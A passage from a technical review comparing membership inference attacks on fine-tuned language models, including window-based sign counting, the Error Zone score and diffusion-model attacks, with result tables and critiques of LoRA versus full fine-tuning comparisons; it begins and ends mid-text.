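Var is the variance of the window sums and f(0) is the height of their density at the centre. For a normal distribution the formula gives 0.64, so the mean is better. If instead 95% of values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and 5% from one with a standard deviation of 10, the variance rises to 5.95, while the density at the centre falls only from 0.399 to 0.381. The efficiency is then 4 × 0.381² × 5.95 = 3.5, so a test based on the mean needs 3.5 times as much data. Chen and colleagues estimate that the efficiency for their window sums typically exceeds 2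 to 5.

The formula assumes that non-members' sums are centred on zero, so that half of their windows are positive. That is unlikely, because non-members' tokens gained 0.331 nats on average. If a share p of non-members' windows is positive, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/(p(1 − p)), and f(0) is the density at zero, wherever the centre lies. Counting signs can still do better if enough window sums are close to zero for membership to change their sign.

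### Results on eleven datasets

Chen and colleagues tested WBC against thirteen other methods on six parts of Cosmopedia and five sets of real text. They report an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best rival, and an average TPR at 1% FPR of 14.6%, against 5.2%. Averaging the results in the paper's tables instead gives AUCs of 0.844 and 0.749 and TPRs of 13.0% and 5.9%. By these averages, WBC finds about twice as many members at 1% FPR as the best rival, rather than the almost three times implied by the reported figures, and misses 87% of members.

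The table compares WBC with the mean log-likelihood change. The gains in nats per token are calculated from the perplexities before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Gain, members | Gain, non-members | AUC, mean change | AUC, WBC | TPR at 1% FPR, mean change | TPR at 1% FPR, WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-News | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.820 | 0.906 | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| XSum | 0.067 | 0.051 | 0.796 | 0.903 | 1.8% | 13.7% |
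| Amazon reviews | 0.243 | 0.208 | 0.804 | 0.901 | 1.5% | 16.3% |
| Stanford courses | 0.374 | 0.335 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 8.0% | 19.4% |
| Web samples | 0.386 | 0.335 | 0.739 | 0.843 | 9.4% | 19.8% |
| Khan Academy | 0.313 | 0.277 | 0.692 | 0.837 | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| Reddit | 0.098 | 0.075 | 0.708 | 0.836 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Mathematical text | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.700 | 0.814 | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| Stories | 0.477 | 0.417 | 0.719 | 0.808 | 7.9% | 16.0% |
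| WikiHow | 0.410 | 0.359 | 0.709 | 0.802 | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| WikiText | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.591 | 0.784 | 1.4% | 2.8% |

WBC beat the mean change on every dataset by both measures. The average gap poorly predicts how well either score separates the groups. Members gained 0.060 nats more than non-members on Stories and only 0.013 more on CC-News, yet both scores had a higher AUC on CC-News. One possible reason is that genre-wide gains were much larger on Stories and varied more from text to text. But at 1% FPR, both scores identified more members on Stories, so this comparison only partly supports the domain-word explanation.

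The results also varied widely with the model. On the Khan Academy lessons, WBC was close to chance for GPT-2 and the smallest Pythia model (160 million parameters). For GPT-J (6 billion parameters), it had an AUC of 0.961 and found 56.6% of members at 1% FPR. Size cannot be the only factor, since Ilić and colleagues found clear gaps in GPT-2 on other data.

WBC depends more on a good reference model than the full-text loss ratio does. When Chen and colleagues replaced the exact base model with the smaller Pythia-1.4B, WBC's AUC on Khan Academy fell from 0.837 to 0.774, while the ratio's fell only from 0.703 to 0.692. With GPT-J as the reference, WBC's AUC was 0.673 and the ratio's was 0.685. Models with different pretraining assign different likelihoods to many tokens for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. These differences can flip the sign of the loss difference in a short window, but some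 of them cancel out over a whole text.

Restricting what the model can learn weakens the signal. With LoRA, where the rank determines the size of the added matrices, WBC's AUC was 0.748 at rank 64 and 0.578 at rank 8. Chen and colleagues also tried DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise to give a formal privacy guarantee. A lower ε means a stronger guarantee, and WBC's AUC was 0.751 at a nominal ε of 8 and 0.561 at 1. These ε values are rough because Chen and colleagues set the noise to 1.1/ε regardless of the batch size or the number of training steps.

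A defence called SOFT paraphrases half the content of the 30% of training texts with the lowest loss. It reduced the AUC to 0.494, about chance level, which is surprising because the other 70% of members were unchanged.

### Why windows help when extreme changes are scattered

Chen and colleagues found that extreme changes were scattered almost at random, which seems to conflict with the use of windows. If the model had memorised particular passages, large changes should cluster there, and a window over the passage would pick them up. The spacing between extreme changes, divided by the spacing expected at random, was 1.049 for members and 1.053 for non-members, so the changes were if anything slightly more evenly spaced than chance would predict. The paper also describes WBC as exploiting clustering, which is inconsistent with this result.

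Chen and colleagues argue that membership leaves many small traces throughout a text, and that adding up a few neighbouring tokens makes them easier to detect. As with averaging over longer texts, the signal grows with the window length w, while ordinary noise grows only with √w. But longer windows overlap more, so they provide fewer independent observations, and each is more likely to contain a large domain-specific gain.

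Short windows did work best in their experiments. On Khan Academy, the AUC peaked at 0.834 with windows of 4 tokens and fell to 0.702 with windows of 32. On Stories, the best length was 3 tokens. Combining ten lengths raised the AUC on Khan Academy only to 0.837, but raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 12.6% to 14.6%. Overlapping the windows mattered more than combining lengths. Without overlap, the AUC was 0.804 and the TPR 7.2%.

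The mathematical argument for an ideal length is weaker. Chen and colleagues take the test's power to be proportional to

(p_w − ½)² · n / (w · p_w(1 − p_w))

where p_w is the chance that a member's window is positive. They write that if doubling w raises p_w − ½ by 40%, power may still fall by 30%. But 1.4² divided by 2 is 0.98, a fall of only 2%, and the change in p_w(1 − p_w) would tend to offset even that. For weak signals, p_w − ½ grows with √w, so its square cancels the w below the line and the length of the window hardly matters. The formula therefore does not explain the sharp decline that they observed.

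A simpler reason for using short windows may be that most tokens barely change. A token whose probability goes from 0.9990 to 0.9991 counts as a rise, just like one whose log-likelihood increases by half a nat, so counting single tokens gives a lot of weight to trivial changes. In a window of three or four tokens, the largest change usually determines whether the window counts as a rise or a fall. Windows therefore retain some information about the size of changes while still limiting the effect of any one outlier.

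Windows add little without the sign step. When Chen and colleagues averaged the window sums on Khan Academy instead of counting the positive ones, the AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.705, close to the 0.692 obtained from the mean token change. Every token except those near the ends falls in the same number of windows, so the average window sum is essentially w times the average token change.

They also compared four ways of combining window sums across several datasets:

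| Score for the text | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Share of windows above zero | 0.835 |
| Lowest window | 0.825 |
| Median window | 0.818 |
| Mean of all windows | 0.728 |

A few very large gains can pull up the mean but have little effect on the other three scores, so the main advantage seems to come from ignoring the far right tail. The result for the lowest window is the paper's best evidence for a gap in the left tail. If "lowest" means the window that gained least or lost most, that one window separates members from non-members almost as well as the count of all windows. A uniform shift of 0.06 nats per token would move the sum of a four-token window by only 0.24, which is probably small compared with how much the worst window varies between texts. Members' worst losses therefore seem milder than non-members' by more than the average gap would suggest.

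### The repeat on a diffusion language model

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the token analysis on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens. The researchers, several of whom worked on both studies, fine-tuned the model on the arXiv part of MIMIR and compared more than 260,000 tokens from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

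The distributions had the same general shape but even heavier tails. Excess kurtosis was 82.9 for members and 89.1 for non-members, and skewness was 7.5 and 7.6. The mean changes were much smaller than for Pythia, at 0.032 and 0.007. The right tails again nearly overlapped, but this time the study described the difference as a consistent shift in the bulk of the distribution, not as a gap in the left tail. The repeat supports the claim that the largest gains reveal little about membership, but it does not clearly confirm where the gap lies.

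This study also checked the domain-specific words directly by dividing the members' average gain by the non-members' for the words with the largest average changes. A ratio of 1 would mean that the word doesn't help distinguish members from non-members.

| Word | Occurrences | Member gain ÷ non-member gain | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph | 23 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Background | 25 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
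| Biography | 50 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Life | 21 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Description | 23 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| List | 39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Only "Background" and "Joseph" have ratios near 1. The other four words gained considerably more in non-members. This fits the idea that large gains are poor evidence of membership, but not the claim that the gains are equal in both groups. Each word occurs 21 to 50 times, so chance could account for much of the variation. It is also odd that "Biography" and "Life" are among the words that changed most in arXiv papers, since they look more like Wikipedia section headings.

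The attack in the diffusion study, SAMA, helps to settle the question about windows because it groups tokens that need not be neighbours. It masks part of the text, draws random groups of ten masked tokens, and counts how often a group's total change is positive. On arXiv papers, SAMA had an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.597 for the loss ratio. In a separate test of group size, the AUC was 0.783 for single tokens, 0.805 for groups of ten and 0.856 for groups of 32. Summing the changes of several tokens before taking the sign therefore helps even when the tokens come from different parts of the text, so the benefit does not depend on memorised passages.

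*JUMP*, from a different group, also fine-tuned LLaDA, this time on Wikipedia articles, and masked one token at a time. It sorted tokens by their likelihood under the base model, not by how much that likelihood changed. Among the 64 least likely tokens in each text, the average change in log-likelihood was 0.174 nats higher for members than for non-members. The gap was much smaller among random or very likely tokens. The attack uses the least likely tokens and clips each change to between −0.41 and +0.41 nats before averaging. Clipping is a compromise between using the mean and using the sign, since small changes keep their size and large ones cannot dominate. Across six kinds of text, the attack had an average AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.819 for SAMA, though some of that improvement may come from the choice of tokens rather than the clipping.

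## Wrongly predicted tokens: the Error Zone study finds the gap in the right tail

The right-tail gap that Ilić and colleagues found concerns only error positions, the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. When they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on XSum, 50.6% of positions were error positions.

### Why wrong guesses should carry more signal

A language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score z_v, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

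p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over all tokens u

The loss at a position is −log p_c, where c is the token that actually comes next. The gradient of this loss is p_c − 1 for the correct token's logit and p_v for the logit of each rival v. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size η would change the logits by

Δz_c = η(1 − p_c) and Δz_v = −η · p_v

The upward push on the correct token's logit is therefore η times 1 minus its probability. It is 0.1η if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and 0.9η if the model gave it 0.1. When the model's top guess is wrong, the correct token's probability cannot exceed 0.5, so the push is at least 0.5η.

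The effect on the log-likelihood is more uneven still, because the step also lowers the rivals. For a small step,

Δ log p_c ≈ η · [(1 − p_c)² + Σ p_v²], summed over the rivals

If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the remaining 0.1, the log-likelihood of the correct token rises by 0.02η. If the correct token has 0.1 and the other has 0.9, it rises by 1.62η, which is 81 times as much.

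Only members receive this push directly. A non-member's token likelihoods change because of what the model learned from other texts. Ilić and colleagues expect this influence to be weaker and less consistent, so they conclude that the gap should be largest at error positions.

The argument applies whenever the correct token has low probability, and a wrong guess is only a convenient sign of that. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and 18 rivals have 0.05 each, the model's top guess is right, but the formula still gives a rise of 0.86η. Training also adjusts weights that all tokens share, so an update for one position affects many others. The argument also does not show whether members' advantage comes from larger gains or smaller losses.

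### The Error Zone score

The attack, EZ-MIA, adds up the rises and the falls at a text's error positions separately and divides one by the other:

P = Σ δ_t over the error positions where δ_t is positive

N = Σ |δ_t| over the error positions where δ_t is negative

EZ = P / N

Here δ_t is the log-likelihood change at position t. In the ferry sentence, the changes were +1.39, +0.41, −0.29 and +0.69. If the fine-tuned model's top prediction was wrong at all four positions, P is 2.49, N is 0.29 and the Error Zone score is 8.6. A score of 1 would mean that the total rise equaled the total fall.

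If the model's top guess had been correct for "at", that position would be excluded, leaving N at zero and the score undefined. Ilić and colleagues classify such a text as a member, since every error token in it became more likely. None of the 2,000 texts they checked had an undefined score.

Dividing removes differences of scale. A text with changes of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.1 has a mean change of 0.07, and one with changes ten times as large has a mean change of 0.67, but both have an Error Zone score of 3. This is useful because hard-to-predict tokens show larger changes in any text, whether or not the model trained on it.

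Within a text, though, the size of each gain still matters, because a single very large gain counts in full toward P and has more effect when the text has few errors. In a test on XSum with a threshold that flagged 10% of non-members, the wrongly flagged texts averaged 94 tokens and 46 errors, compared with 363 and 189 for all non-members. Ilić and colleagues attribute these false alarms to texts that the base model happened to predict badly. A ratio of two sums with few terms also varies more by chance, which would produce the same pattern.

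The members that the test missed were longer than average, at 430 tokens against 354, and the mean change at their errors was −0.15, compared with +0.30 for all members. Fine-tuning had made their error tokens less likely on average, even though it had trained on them. This is awkward for a simple reading of the paper's model of the change,

δ_t = M_t + G_t

in which M_t is the effect of training on the text itself, assumed never to be negative, and G_t is the effect of training on everything else. The model survives only if G_t was negative enough in these texts to outweigh M_t.

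The table compares the Error Zone score with the mean log-likelihood change over all tokens in the main experiments.

| Dataset | Model | AUC, mean change | AUC, EZ | TPR at 1% FPR, mean change | TPR at 1% FPR, EZ | TPR at 0.1% FPR, EZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | GPT-2, full | 0.810 | 0.984 | 5.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| | GPT-J, LoRA | 0.615 | 0.781 | 2.7% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| | Llama-2, LoRA | 0.623 | 0.771 | 2.5% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
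| AG News | GPT-2, full | 0.773 | 0.950 | 2.0% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| | GPT-J, LoRA | 0.828 | 0.955 | 3.1% | 42.6% | 5.7% |
| | Llama-2, LoRA | 0.844 | 0.961 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 14.6% |
| XSum | GPT-2, full | 0.961 | 0.993 | 14.7% | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| | GPT-J, LoRA | 0.787 | 0.860 | 6.2% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| | Llama-2, LoRA | 0.799 | 0.840 | 5.5% | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The Error Zone score performed best in every row, with by far the largest margins at low false-positive rates. On WikiText with GPT-2, it found nearly 13 times as many members at 1% FPR as the mean change did. SPV-MIA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, trains its own reference model on text that the target model generates. It found 17.5% of members in the same GPT-2 test, though its AUC was slightly higher than EZ-MIA's on WikiText with Llama-2 (0.780 against 0.771). EZ-MIA's advantage at low false-positive rates also doesn't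 hold everywhere, since it found no more than 3.4% of members on Enron emails.

Both the choice of error positions and the ratio could contribute to the improvement. In the smaller test with GPT-2-XL, the ratio's AUC was 0.895 on wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 on correctly predicted ones. Errors are more informative, but correct predictions also help distinguish members from non-members. At error positions, the plain mean change did almost as well as the ratio. Ilić and colleagues give no result for the ratio over all tokens, which is needed to separate the two effects.

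*PACZero* (2026), by other researchers, proposes a private fine-tuning method and includes EZ-MIA in its privacy audit. For most of the attacks it uses, the audit compares the attack's AUC with its AUC on models that never trained on the texts, so that differences between the member and non-member texts do not count as leakage.

### How often the correct token moved up the ranking

To test the gradient argument directly, Ilić and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by probability at each position before and after fine-tuning, then counted how often the correct token had moved up.

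| Configuration | Errors, members | Errors, non-members | Gap | Correct guesses, members | Correct guesses, non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2, full | 0.691 | 0.518 | 0.173 | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.043 |
| AG News, Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 0.564 | 0.477 | 0.087 | 0.151 | 0.131 | 0.020 |
| Swallow-Code (Python), Stable-Code-3B, LoRA | 0.495 | 0.404 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.014 |

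With GPT-2 on WikiText, the correct token's rank improved at 69.1% of wrongly predicted positions in members and 51.8% in non-members. At correctly predicted positions, it improved in 32.1% of cases for members and 27.8% for non-members. The gap between members and non-members was at least four times as large at errors as at correct predictions in all three configurations, which cover two fine-tuning methods and both prose and code.

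Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. At a correctly predicted position, the fine-tuned model ranks the correct token first, so the token's rank improved only if the base model had ranked it lower. Many already ranked first and could not improve. The 32.1% is therefore the share of the fine-tuned model's correct predictions on members that the base model had got wrong. These tokens include some of fine-tuning's clearest successes, and the Error Zone score leaves them out because they are no longer errors.

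A fairer comparison divides each gap by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with the same average rate. By that measure, the gap is still three to four times as large at errors as elsewhere, though this concentration is somewhat weaker than in the raw figures.

A rough calculation shows why a difference of 17 percentage points per token can identify texts so well. If half of a text's 128 tokens were errors, the correct token's rank would improve at about 44 of the 64 errors in a typical member and 33 in a typical non-member. If tokens were independent, each count would have a standard deviation of about 4, and a test based on the count would have an AUC of about 0.98, close to the Error Zone score's 0.984. Tokens are not independent, so the agreement may be partly luck.

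### The quantiles of the log-likelihood changes

In the paper's appendix, Ilić and colleagues examine the distribution of changes at error positions, with texts sorted into five groups by how hard they were for the base model. In the easiest group, the mean change at errors was 0.312 nats for members and 0.041 for non-members. In the hardest group, the means were 0.279 and 0.005. The gap was about 0.27 nats in both groups, so membership had much the same average effect on easy and hard texts.

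The Error Zone study then tested whether membership simply shifts the whole distribution to the right. It subtracted the difference in means from the members' changes and compared the result with the non-members' changes. The two distributions would coincide if membership caused only a shift, but they still differed, with a KS statistic (the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions) of 0.120 and p below 0.0001.

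The first four columns below give the paper's quantiles. The last column adds back a difference in means of about 0.28 nats, calculated from the reported averages of +0.30 for members and +0.02 for non-members on XSum with GPT-2-XL. The appendix does not name the model and dataset behind the quantiles, but the averages in its five difficulty groups match these two averages.

| Percentile | Members, after removing the mean difference | Non-members | Gap | Approximate gap with the mean difference restored |
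|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −0.599 | −0.518 | −0.081 | +0.20 |
| 25th | −0.358 | −0.247 | −0.111 | +0.17 |
| 50th | −0.115 | −0.021 | −0.094 | +0.19 |
| 75th | +0.223 | +0.205 | +0.018 | +0.30 |
| 90th | +0.699 | +0.493 | +0.206 | +0.49 |

The researchers had set the difference in means to zero, and quantile gaps average out to that difference, so a large positive gap on the right must be offset by negative gaps elsewhere. These negative gaps therefore do not mean that fine-tuning lowered the likelihood of members' tokens more than that of non-members' tokens.

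When the difference in means is added back, members are ahead of non-members at every percentile, by roughly 0.20 nats at the 10th and more than twice that at the 90th. So at error positions, the largest gains do carry information about membership.

Ilić and colleagues judge the remaining difference to be "modest and not practically significant". They mean that the difference in shape left after subtracting the shift does not seriously violate the assumption of a uniform shift. The judgment does not cover the shift itself or the privacy risk. In the same paper, they report finding 82.6% of members at 1% FPR on XSum and call the risks substantially greater than previously understood.

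The Error Zone study is less convincing about the shape of the difference that remains after removing the mean shift. It says that the distributions align closely across the central 80% (the 10th to 90th percentiles) and diverge mainly from the 90th percentile upwards. But the gaps within the central 80% are not small. At the 25th percentile the gap is 0.111 nats, which is about a quarter of the non-members' interquartile range and 40% of the mean shift that the study removed.

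The KS statistic supports the same conclusion. The non-members' 25th percentile is −0.247, and interpolating between the members' quantiles suggests that about 36% of the adjusted members' changes lie below that value. This difference of 11 percentage points is nearly as large as the KS statistic of 0.120, so the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distributions is probably near that percentile, well inside the region that supposedly aligns. The right tail has the largest difference in nats, but it contains few tokens, so a wide gap there can affect only a small share of the distribution.

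### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

Ilić and colleagues tested how the training method affects leakage by fine-tuning three models on XSum, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 16.

| Model | AUC, full | AUC, LoRA | TPR at 1% FPR, full | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 0.553 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 0.835 | 98.6% | 7.7% |
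| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 0.840 | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Switching to LoRA cut detection by a factor of 55 for GPT-2 and about 6 for Llama-2. The researchers conclude from this that privacy risk depends mainly on the fine-tuning method, not on model size.

Their other results don't fit that conclusion well. On AG News, Llama-2 with LoRA leaked more than GPT-2 with full fine-tuning (46.7% of members found, against 39.4%). On PubMed abstracts, the test found 46.4% of members in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 6.5% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though both had the same LoRA settings. LoRA's protection evidently depends heavily on the model and the data.

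The comparison may also not have been fair. Ilić and colleagues list the same learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁴, for every full and LoRA run, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found an even bigger difference across nine models and four commercial datasets, with best rates of about 1 × 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

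If those figures apply, the rate on XSum was ten times too low for LoRA and about three times too high for full fine-tuning. The LoRA models would have learned too little from any text, while the fully fine-tuned ones may have fitted their training texts too closely. Both errors would widen the gap in leakage between the two methods. The smallest model O'Neill and colleagues tested has 600 million parameters, so their figures may not apply exactly to GPT-2.

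Ilić and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate validation texts, which limits overfitting but doesn't correct for a LoRA run that learned too slowly. The paper reports no validation losses for either method and no settings for the LoRA run on GPT-2. The AUC of 0.553 could therefore mean that LoRA protected the members, or that the model had hardly changed.

A matched comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning should be possible. O'Neill and colleagues found that, with tuned learning rates, LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss. They did not measure leakage.

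Several other studies help to fill the gap. On the Khan Academy lessons, Chen and colleagues give perplexity alongside the success of their window-based attack, WBC:

| Fine-tuning | Share of weights trained | Perplexity | AUC, WBC | TPR at 1% FPR, WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 3.49 | 0.837 | 14.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.75% | 3.77 | 0.748 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.38% | 3.82 | 0.698 | 4.8% |
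| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.19% | 3.88 | 0.634 | 2.9% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.09% | 3.93 | 0.578 | 1.8% |

Every LoRA model leaked less than the fully fine-tuned one, but each also predicted text less well. At rank 64, the loss was 0.077 nats per token higher, which is substantial given that full fine-tuning improved non-members by only 0.277 nats. Going from rank 64 to rank 8 was a better trade-off, since the loss rose by a further 0.042 nats while the part of the AUC above chance fell by more than two-thirds. Lower rank therefore seems to limit memorisation more than it limits general learning.

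Lower attack success also came with higher perplexity in the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B. Chen and colleagues report that LoRA at rank 256 reduced the AUC of their attack from 0.850 to 0.528 and raised perplexity from 12.04 to 13.27. At rank 1,024, the AUC was 0.638 and perplexity was 12.61.

Two studies come closer to a fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) used a separate learning rate for each method, 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. LoRA still leaked considerably less, with slightly higher perplexity. *SOFT* (2025), which introduced the paraphrasing defence, trained Pythia-6.9B until both methods performed equally well, which took five epochs with LoRA. LoRA again gave better protection overall, although attacks that use a reference model still worked against it.

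*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) provides a counterexample. A likelihood-ratio attack against Llama-2-7B succeeded about equally often with either method, and if anything slightly more often with LoRA. On balance, LoRA probably reduces leakage at equal performance, but the evidence from matched comparisons is thin and does not support a reduction as large as 55-fold.

### Copying as a different measure of leakage

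Ilić and colleagues also cite Wang and Li (2025), *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, in support of their LoRA result, but that study instead measured whether fine-tuned models reproduce their training texts. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes on arXiv papers for ten epochs, generated 1,000 samples from each, and ran plagiarism-detection software on the samples. They also varied how many times each paper appeared in the data to see the effect of repetition.

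With full fine-tuning, copying increased with model size and repetition. When each paper appeared 20 times, the software classed more than half of the samples as paraphrases of training text. With LoRA, it found almost no copying at any model size or level of repetition. The same was true when Wang and Li trained only the last two layers and the output layer.

These tests examined generated text, so they cannot show that LoRA hides membership. A model may never reproduce a training text and still give it a slightly higher probability because it was trained on it. The Error Zone test still found 17.6% of members on XSum when Llama-2 was fine-tuned with LoRA. Membership inference results are also an unreliable guide to what a model will generate. Wang and Li note that earlier work, which used membership inference as one of its measures, found the most memorisation in models with only the output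 layer trained, nearly the opposite of their own result.

The two studies also share a weakness. Wang and Li report a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, for their comparison on arXiv papers, and added LoRA matrices only to the attention layers. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns much less well this way than when it covers the other layers, even with a similar number of trainable weights.

The performance scores also don't settle whether the models had learned equally much, because the scores barely changed with fine-tuning. Wang and Li used ROUGE-L, which measures how much generated text overlaps with a reference answer. On 10,000 medical dialogues, GPT-2 scored 0.081 before fine-tuning, 0.082 after LoRA and 0.084 after full fine-tuning.

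### More epochs and more data

Leakage appears early in training and grows with repetition. Ilić and colleagues measured it during full fine-tuning of GPT-2-XL on XSum, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. After one epoch, the Error Zone score had an AUC of 0.895 and identified 54.1% of members at 1% FPR. After three epochs, the figures were 0.957 and 90.2%. The AUC rose with the gap between training and test loss, the usual measure of overfitting, but three checkpoints are too few to establish a precise relationship.

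Ran and colleagues saw the same difference widen with each epoch when they fine-tuned with LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss began to worsen after about two epochs, while the quality of the model's answers did not improve. On data like theirs, a third epoch would expose members more for little or no benefit.

Batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each update, also matters. Amit and colleagues found that larger batches gave good protection against membership inference in models fine-tuned to classify tweets and film reviews. One likely reason is that larger batches mean fewer updates for a given number of epochs.

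More training data weakens the signal from each text. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on WikiText with LoRA, using up to 250,000 members:

| Members | AUC, loss alone | AUC, mean change | AUC, EZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

Each fivefold increase in the training data lowered the Error Zone score's AUC by 0.073. Even with 250,000 members, the score separated members from non-members better than the mean change did with 10,000. The decline suggests that experiments on small datasets overstate the risk to a typical text in a much larger dataset, at least with LoRA and similar training settings.

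Within a single dataset, how easily a text can be identified as training data also depends on when the model saw it. Lu and colleagues divided a training set into ten equal parts and presented them in the same order every epoch. With a constant learning rate, texts in the later parts were easier to identify, presumably because fewer later updates had overwritten their effect. When the learning rate rose and then gradually fell towards zero, vulnerability peaked partway through the order and then dropped sharply, since the last updates were too small to leave much trace. They repeated the experiment with the parts in a different order and confirmed that timing, not content, produced the pattern.

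## Why the two studies place the gap in opposite tails

Chen and colleagues found the largest gap between members and non-members among the tokens that fine-tuning had made less likely, while Ilić and colleagues found it among the tokens whose log-likelihood had risen most. These findings are compatible because the researchers looked at different tokens, only one group removed the difference in means, and they measured the distance between the distributions in different ways. They also used different models and texts, so part of the contrast may be real.

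### Which tokens each study compared

Chen and colleagues included every token, while Ilić and colleagues kept only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. This difference affects the right tail most. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a common domain word enough to make it the top guess, the position is no longer an error and is excluded. In the earlier example, "lesson" rose from 0.05 to 0.50 after "In this", which would normally make it the top guess. Such gains are about as common in non-members as in members, so excluding them should make the remaining large gains better evidence of membership. This is an inference, since neither study counted the large gains at error positions and at other positions.

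A comparison over all tokens also includes many that provide almost no information about membership. One version of the attack in *JUMP* uses only the fine-tuned diffusion model. It scores each token by subtracting the average log-likelihood under the model's predicted distribution at that position from the token's own log-likelihood. About half of all tokens had a probability above 0.99, and on these tokens members scored no higher than non-members. On the remaining tokens, members scored 0.048 higher on average for LLaDA and 0.070 higher for Dream, another diffusion model.

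The two studies also used different data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on synthetic lessons at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The Error Zone quantiles appear to come from GPT-2-XL, which Ilić and colleagues trained on XSum news articles at 1 × 10⁻⁴. Non-members' tokens gained 0.331 nats on average in the lessons, but only about 0.02 at the error positions in the news articles. The news articles may therefore have had fewer of the large shared gains that hide the members' advantage in the right tail, though leaving out the correct guesses could also explain much of the difference. Neither study reports both comparisons on the same model and texts, which would be needed to separate the effect of the data from that of the token selection.

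### Raw changes and centred changes

Chen and colleagues plotted the raw changes in token log-likelihood, while Ilić and colleagues first removed the difference in means between members and non-members, about 0.28 nats. When that difference is added back, the changes are higher for members at all five percentiles. The studies therefore agree that in the left tail, where the changes are lowest, members have higher values than non-members.

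Ilić and colleagues do not say whether their quantiles describe single tokens or averages over texts, but a rough reconstruction suggests single tokens. Interpolating between the restored quantiles gives an AUC of about 0.64, meaning that a random member value exceeds a random non-member value about 64% of the time. Text averages should separate members from non-members much better, because the mean change at a text's error positions had an AUC of 0.877 in the same paper.

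The spread of the values supports this reading. If text averages were roughly normal, an AUC of 0.877 and a mean difference of 0.28 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.17 nats. But the non-members' 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.01 nats apart, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.39. None of this is conclusive, because only five quantiles are available.

Averaging over tokens can change what a tail looks like. In the diffusion-model study, Chen and colleagues found that the right tails for members and non-members nearly overlapped when they looked at single tokens. They then hid 100 random sets of tokens in each text and averaged the changes within each set. Members had a clearly heavier right tail in these averages. Averaging reduces the effect of extreme changes in single tokens, while small gains across many tokens add up.

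### Three ways to measure the largest gap

"The largest gap" can mean any of these:

- The quantile gap is the difference in value at the same percentile, in nats.
- The difference in cumulative share compares how many tokens in each group fall below the same value. The KS statistic is the largest such difference.
- The density ratio compares how common a given change is in the two groups. On a log-scale plot, the vertical distance between the curves shows this ratio.

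The quantile gap and the difference in cumulative share can peak at different points in the distribution, even for the same data. In the Error Zone table, with the means equalised, the quantile gap is largest at the 90th percentile, while the difference in cumulative share is largest somewhere between the non-members' 25th and 50th percentiles, where tokens are more densely packed.

Adding back the difference in means leaves the largest quantile gap at the 90th percentile, but moves the largest difference in the share of tokens above a given gain to around the non-members' 75th percentile. By interpolation, about 47% of members' tokens and 25% of non-members' tokens gained more than 0.205 nats, a difference of 22 percentage points. The reported KS statistic of 0.120 therefore understates the gap between the raw distributions.

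Chen and colleagues plot the density ratio, which five quantiles are too few to recover. Their statement about the left tail and Ilić and colleagues' statement about the 90th percentile therefore refer to different quantities.

### An example that gives both results

An invented example shows how the same data can produce both findings. Suppose the log-likelihood changes for non-members' tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The changes for members' tokens follow the same distribution, except that a random fifth of them are increased by 1, which makes the members' mean 0.2 higher. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded values.

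| Percentile | Non-members | Members | Gap | Gap after removing the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
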